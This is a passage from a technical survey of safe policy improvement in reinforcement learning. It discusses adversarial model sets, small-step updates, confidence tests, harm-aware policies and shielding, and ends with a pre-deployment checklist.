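The safety proof assumes that the adversary finds the worst model in the set. A trained adversary may not find it, and evaluating the policy in a less harmful model overestimates its worst-case improvement over the baseline. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the safety property breaks if the adversary is too weak.

Gradient steps can miss the worst case even in a tiny problem. In an earlier example, the baseline and the new policy show the same offer on a page where a purchase is worth 10. The baseline brings 40 per cent of visitors there. Let the new policy bring a share $q$ between 0.2 and 0.6, let visitors buy with probability $p$ between 0 and 1, and add a certain gain of 1 for the new policy. The improvement is

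$$1+10\,p\,(q-0.4).$$

The worst case is $p=1$ and $q=0.2$, where the company loses 1. Suppose the adversary starts at $p=0.1$ and $q=0.6$. The new policy brings more visitors to the page than the baseline does, so small steps make purchases rarer, and $p$ reaches 0 while $q$ is still above 0.4. Once nobody buys, changing $q$ has no effect, so the adversary stops without finding the worst case and returns an improvement of 1.

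Some of ARMOR's results suggest that its good scores don't depend on finding the worst model. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a version whose model was only fitted to the logs, leaving the critic as the only adversary. This version has no guarantee, but it scored 100.4 on the medium hopper data, against 101.4 for the full method. On the hopper replay data it was worse and less stable, with an average of 82.7 and a standard deviation of 23.1, compared with 97.1 and 4.8 for the full method.

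The starting point also mattered. In the tests with an expert baseline, the learner's policy was the baseline's action plus a learned correction. When Bhardwaj and colleagues instead trained the initial policy to imitate the baseline on the logged states, the learner stayed safe on some tasks but ended up far below the baseline on others. The theorem assumes an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on the starting point, but some of the observed safety seems to come from starting at the baseline.

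The numbers in the theorems are also far from those in the experiments. ARMOR's model network has at least a quarter of a million weights. If each takes 32 bits, $\log|\mathcal M|$ is at least 5.8 million. With $\gamma=0.99$, perfect coverage and a leading constant of 1, it would take more than 200 billion transitions to bring the bound on the shortfall below $V_{\max}$. This crude count treats every setting of the weights as a separate model, and a finer measure might give a much smaller number. But the experiments didn't set $\alpha$ from the theorem, since the relaxed game replaces it with $\beta$ and $\lambda$.

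### Small steps without an adversary

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) limits how far the policy can move, as SPIBB does, but applies the limit repeatedly while the agent is still collecting data. The current policy is the baseline for the next one. The method has no adversary and doesn't optimise a worst case, so it isn't a form of relative pessimism.

These methods address the problem that a model can be accurate on average but badly wrong in places the current policy rarely visits. In one example from this work, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where every reward is negative. The current policy almost never goes there, so the mistake hardly affects the model's average error, but the policy that is best according to the model goes straight to that region.

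Their remedy is to limit how much each update can change an action's probability. The new probability divided by the old one must lie between $2-C$ and $C$, for a constant $C$ between 1 and 2. With $C=1.2$, an action with a probability of 0.5 can move anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The agent can therefore enter a rarely visited region only gradually, collecting data as it goes. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and exact advantages, such updates never make the policy worse and eventually reach the optimum.

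When the agent uses a learned model, the true improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus an error term $\zeta$:

$$\zeta=T\left(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K_V L_P\right)\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the average episode length, $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, $K_V$ limits how sharply values can change between similar states, and $D$ is the largest factor by which any action's probability rises. This theorem improves on earlier ones by using average errors over the current policy's data, which the agent can measure, instead of the largest errors anywhere.

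The formula requires $D<1/\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.99$, an action's probability can rise by only about 1 per cent of its current value in one update. Even with $D=1.005$, an average reward error of 0.001 in episodes of 1,000 steps gives $\zeta\approx302$, even if the model predicts next states perfectly. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, two returns can't differ by more than 200, so the guarantee is trivial.

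The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the strict limit with the clipping rule from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability outside a chosen range but doesn't prevent such moves. PPO programs usually allow changes of 10 or 20 per cent, so with $\gamma=0.99$ their updates would not meet the theorem's condition. DeepSPI also subtracts the model's prediction errors from each action's estimated advantage, to keep changes in how the network represents states within the same limits.

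Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games that sometimes repeated the previous action, which made them less predictable. DeepSPI had better overall scores than PPO and a version of PPO that learned a model without DeepSPI's limits, and it predicted next states more accurately than the latter. DreamSPI, the variant closest to planning with an inaccurate model, improved its policy only on trajectories generated by the model. It learned something in several games but had a lower median score than the methods it was compared with. The overall scores measure how well the agents learned to play, so they don't show how often an update made a policy worse.

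## Testing the new policy and recognising failure

Benchmark scores measure how a method performs over many runs, but a company has to judge the one policy it deploys. The policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline is usually too hard to compute exactly, but the company can calculate upper and lower bounds on it. It can also test the policy on data that wasn't used to choose it.

### Limits that are easy to compute

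For any policy $\pi$ and any models $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_k$ that the company picks from $\Xi$,

$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,\xi)-\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\ \le\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\bigr)\ \le\ \min_{i}\bigl(\rho(\pi,\xi_i)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi_i)\bigr).$$

The company wants to know the middle term. If the lower limit is positive, the policy passes the earlier accept-or-reject test. If the upper limit is negative, the company has found a model in which the policy does worse than the baseline, so it has no guarantee that the policy will do at least as well as the baseline.

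A negative lower limit is not evidence against a policy. In the earlier two-state problem the lower limit is $-9-10=-19$, although the new policy gains exactly 1 in both models.

The performance-difference identity gives a tighter lower limit for a little more work:

1. For each state, compute the lowest and highest return that the baseline could earn from there onward.
2. In each state, find the lowest average advantage of the new policy's actions that these ranges and the error function allow. Where the new policy copies the baseline, this is zero.
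3. Treat these advantages as rewards and compute the new policy's worst-case return.

In the two-state problem this limit is 1, which is the exact answer. In other problems the result can be too low, because step 2 may assume that a page is valuable in one state and worthless in another.

The upper limit depends on which models the company tries. In the example where gradient steps missed the worst case, the improvement was $1+10\,p\,(q-0.4)$. About 8 per cent of models drawn uniformly at random show a loss there, so 50 draws would find one 98 per cent of the time. Random draws work much less well when many transitions are uncertain. If a loss requires ten transitions all to fall in the worst tenth of their ranges, only one draw in ten billion will show it. Better starting points are the model that is worst for the new policy and the model that is best for the baseline, both of which the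 company already has from computing the lower limit.

### Testing on separate data

A statistical test can work without $\Xi$. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum acceptable return and an error rate $\delta$. The algorithm has at most a probability $\delta$ of outputting a policy whose return is below that minimum. A company that wants an improvement would set the minimum at the baseline's return. The paper tests the algorithm on a small grid, a standard car-control problem and a digital marketing application with real data.

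Tests of this kind use one part of the data to choose a candidate and another to test it. If the company used the same data for both, the candidate would look better than it is, for the same reason that the luckiest of the ten offers did in the first example.

Suppose that returns lie between −10 and 10 and that the company already knows the baseline's return. It runs the new policy for $n$ independent trial episodes, each a complete run from a starting state. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true return is no lower than the observed average minus

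$$20\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, this margin falls to 1 at about 600 episodes, which is therefore enough to certify an observed gain of 1. But a policy whose true gain is exactly 1 will have an observed gain below 1 about half the time. To be 95 per cent sure that such a policy passes, the company should plan for about 2,400 episodes. If it also has to measure the baseline's return, it needs about 1,200 episodes of each policy to certify an observed difference of 1.

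A t-test needs far fewer episodes when returns don't vary much, because it uses their observed spread instead of the largest possible one. With a standard deviation of 4, about 45 episodes are enough to certify an observed gain of 1. But the test is only approximate, and it can give the wrong answer when large losses are rare. Suppose a policy earns 0.05 more than the baseline in 99 per cent of episodes and 10 less in the other 1 per cent, so it does about 0.05 worse on average. If nothing else varies, 45 episodes have a 64 per cent chance of including no large loss, in which case the policy passes the test.

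### Why old logs need more data

A trial exposes people to an untested policy. The company can avoid this by estimating the new policy's return from logs collected under another policy. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) describes how to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's return from such logs.

The basic method reweights the records, as in the earlier hospital example. Suppose each record contains one decision, and the old policy took the new policy's preferred action 10 per cent of the time. Nine in ten records then contain no evidence about that action, and each remaining record counts ten times. The weighted returns lie between −100 and 100, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 100 times as much data, or about 60,000 records.

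The weights multiply when there are several decisions. If the old policy took the preferred action half the time at each of ten steps, only one logged run in 1,024 follows the new policy throughout, and that run has a weight of 1,024. The same calculation then requires more than 600 million runs. A sharper inequality would reduce this number but could not make up for runs missing from the logs.

A new policy that makes fewer changes to the baseline is also easier to test, because any record where both policies would take the same action cancels out of the estimated difference between them.

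Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, apply this idea to one-off decisions about whether to treat someone. Their algorithm divides its training data in half. On the first half, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value and all policies that are nearly as good. It then modifies each near-best policy to abstain wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. On the second half, it chooses among the abstaining policies, scoring each abstention as the value of a random guess plus a small bonus. The baseline decides wherever the chosen policy abstains.

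The new policy must still pass a test on separate data. The algorithm tries five bonuses in order, from 0 to 0.2, and returns the first policy whose estimated gain has a lower confidence bound above zero. Larger bonuses lead to more abstention. Because there are five chances of a false success, each test has an error rate of 1 per cent rather than 5.

In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the algorithm returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 per cent of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more records, it improved on the baseline more often and by more than the other methods, which included two versions of the 2015 algorithm. With 500 or fewer, skipping the abstention and testing only the policy with the highest estimated value worked better, probably partly because a test at 1 per cent needs about twice as much data as one at 5 per cent to certify the same gain.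 Sawarni and colleagues consider only two treatments and assume no hidden confounding.

Repeated attempts need a similar correction. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes a version that runs the algorithm repeatedly, and the original paper gave $2\delta$ as the limit on the total error probability for any number of rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. Ten rounds at 5 per cent each therefore have a total limit of 50 per cent, not 10. A company that wants at most a 5 per cent chance of error over ten rounds should use 0.5 per cent in each.

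### How failures show up

If the true model is outside $\Xi$, the guarantees based on $\Xi$ no longer hold. One way to detect this is to build the set from older logs and compare it with newer ones. In the earlier example, the set puts the current offer's acceptance rate between 3.3 and 6.7 per cent. If only 100 of the next 5,000 visitors accept, the rate is 2 per cent, which is too far below that range to be due to chance. This check covers only actions that the company still takes. It also misses confounding, because new decisions by the same staff will have the same bias. In that case the first sign may be a trial in which the new policy earns clearly less than its worst-case return.

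A set that is too wide has a different symptom. The new policy copies the baseline almost everywhere, even though the nominal model predicts a large gain. To find out whether more data would help, the company can halve every error bound and solve the problem again. If the policy changes, about four times as much data might justify the change. If the company still gets the baseline with every error set to zero, the baseline is already the best policy in the nominal model, and tighter bounds around that model won't help. (These are diagnostic runs, and their policies have no guarantee.)

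An apparent gain can also come from underestimating the baseline, as in the example where the approximate algorithm ignored the baseline's errors. If the company has been running the baseline, it can compare the model's prediction of the baseline's return with the average return in its logs. A clear difference means that the model is wrong or that conditions have changed. If the logs come from a quiet summer and the trial takes place in December, even the baseline may earn a higher return in the trial than in the logs. Assigning visitors at random to the two policies over the same period removes this problem.

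Even a correctly measured improvement may mean little if the baseline is poor. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse synthetic records of HIV treatment in which the historical policy has an estimated outcome of 3.345, while choosing treatments at random gives 3.360. A policy could therefore improve on historical practice and still be no better than random choice. To detect this, a company has to compare the new policy with something besides the baseline, such as random choice or a simple rule.

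### When the average rises but some people lose

Because safety is defined only on average, a policy can pass all of these tests and still hurt some people. Li and colleagues illustrate this with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but half of those operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 but reduces the share of harmful decisions from one half to one quarter.

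Li and colleagues count a decision as harmful if its outcome is worse than a reference action would have produced for the same person. Their method subtracts $\beta$ times the estimated probability of harm from each outcome, then looks for the policy with the highest return. They also define harm relative to a reference policy, comparing each action with the one that policy would have taken in the same state. That definition is closer to baseline regret, but their experiments use a fixed reference treatment.

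The HIV data cover 8,916 synthetic patients over 60 months. The ranges in the table come from three assumptions about how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are correlated.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Random treatment | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| No harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Harm penalty, $\beta=3$ | 5.317 to 5.701 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
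| Harm penalty, $\beta=7$ | 4.901 to 5.095 | 0.065 to 0.077 |

Outcomes with a penalty are 6 to 19 per cent lower than those without one, though Li and colleagues describe them as comparable. This reduction may be reasonable, given that the penalty cuts the harm rate by half or more.

These harm rates are much less certain than the average outcomes. Nobody can observe a patient under two treatments at the same moment, so each harm rate depends on an assumed correlation between the two outcomes. Suppose one treatment is better by 1 on average and outcomes under each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The better treatment then harms 36 per cent of patients if the two outcomes are uncorrelated, and none if they are perfectly correlated. Even a perfect randomised trial would give the same averages in both cases.

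The evaluation also uses the same estimated harm rates that the method was trained to reduce, a practice that Bastani and colleagues criticised. It averages over the states that patients reached under historical treatment, although a new policy would lead to different states.

Reducing harm can conflict with beating the baseline. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, a penalty of $\beta=0.1$ lowered the average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and reduced the outcome by only 2 per cent. (The main text attributes this result to $\beta=0.5$, but the supplementary tables show that it came from $\beta=0.1$.) At $\beta=0.5$, the outcome was 26 per cent lower. At $\beta=0.9$, it was 0.98, below the 1.25 achieved by the policy that produced the data.

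Losses to whole groups are easier to measure, because a trial can estimate each group's average directly, but it needs more data. With ten groups and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, certifying an observed gain of 1 in a group takes about 1,060 episodes from that group, if the baseline's return in each group is known.

### Ruling out dangerous actions

Galesloot and colleagues add a "shield" for harms that a company can describe as states to avoid. It removes dangerous actions before the search for a better policy begins. The user must list the unsafe states and the target states, and know which transitions are possible. The algorithm estimates a range for each transition probability and computes each action's worst-case chance of failing to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. It removes any action for which this chance is at least a threshold $\theta$. If the baseline used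 a removed action, the algorithm divides that action's probability equally among the remaining actions. It then improves the policy with SPIBB or DUIPI.

Shielding was tested on four problems with 1,000 runs each, including a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. It improved both the average and the worst 1 per cent of runs when data were scarce, but made little difference with large datasets. In the maze, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

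Some of this advantage probably comes from extra information, because the unshielded methods did not know which states were unsafe. In the randomly generated problems, each probability estimated from 20 samples of an action has a margin of 0.49 on either side, so the data alone could not have identified many dangerous actions.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the risk calculation for each action assumes that the policy will behave as safely as possible afterwards and ignores risks already taken. Suppose one action leads safely to the target, while another earns more but has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise returns to the same state. With $\theta=0.2$, which Galesloot and colleagues used in three of the four problems, a shield with the correct probabilities would allow the risky action every time. A policy that took it ten times would have a 65 per cent chance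 of disaster.

The comparison changes too, because the new policy is now measured against the shielded baseline. If removing actions has made the baseline worse, the new policy may improve on it and still be worse than the company's original policy. Galesloot and colleagues also note that overly wide ranges make the shield overcautious, while overly narrow ones can hide real risks.

### A checklist before deployment

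1. Measure the baseline's return directly, and compare it with random choice and a simple alternative rule.
2. Check $\Xi$ against logs that were not used to build it. Write down any hidden factors or recent changes that it does not allow for.
3. Compute the lower and upper limits on the worst-case improvement. Look closely at any model in which the new policy loses, and reject the policy if that model is plausible.
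4. Before looking at the test data, fix the error rate, the smallest gain worth having and the number of policies to test.
5. Count how many logged runs follow the new policy. If there are too few, plan a trial.
6. List the groups that must not lose and the states that the policy must avoid, and set a separate limit for each.
7. Start with a small share of cases, assigned at random, and keep the baseline running alongside. Decide in advance which results would end the trial.
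8. If the evidence is inconclusive, keep the baseline and collect data on the decisions where the two policies differ.
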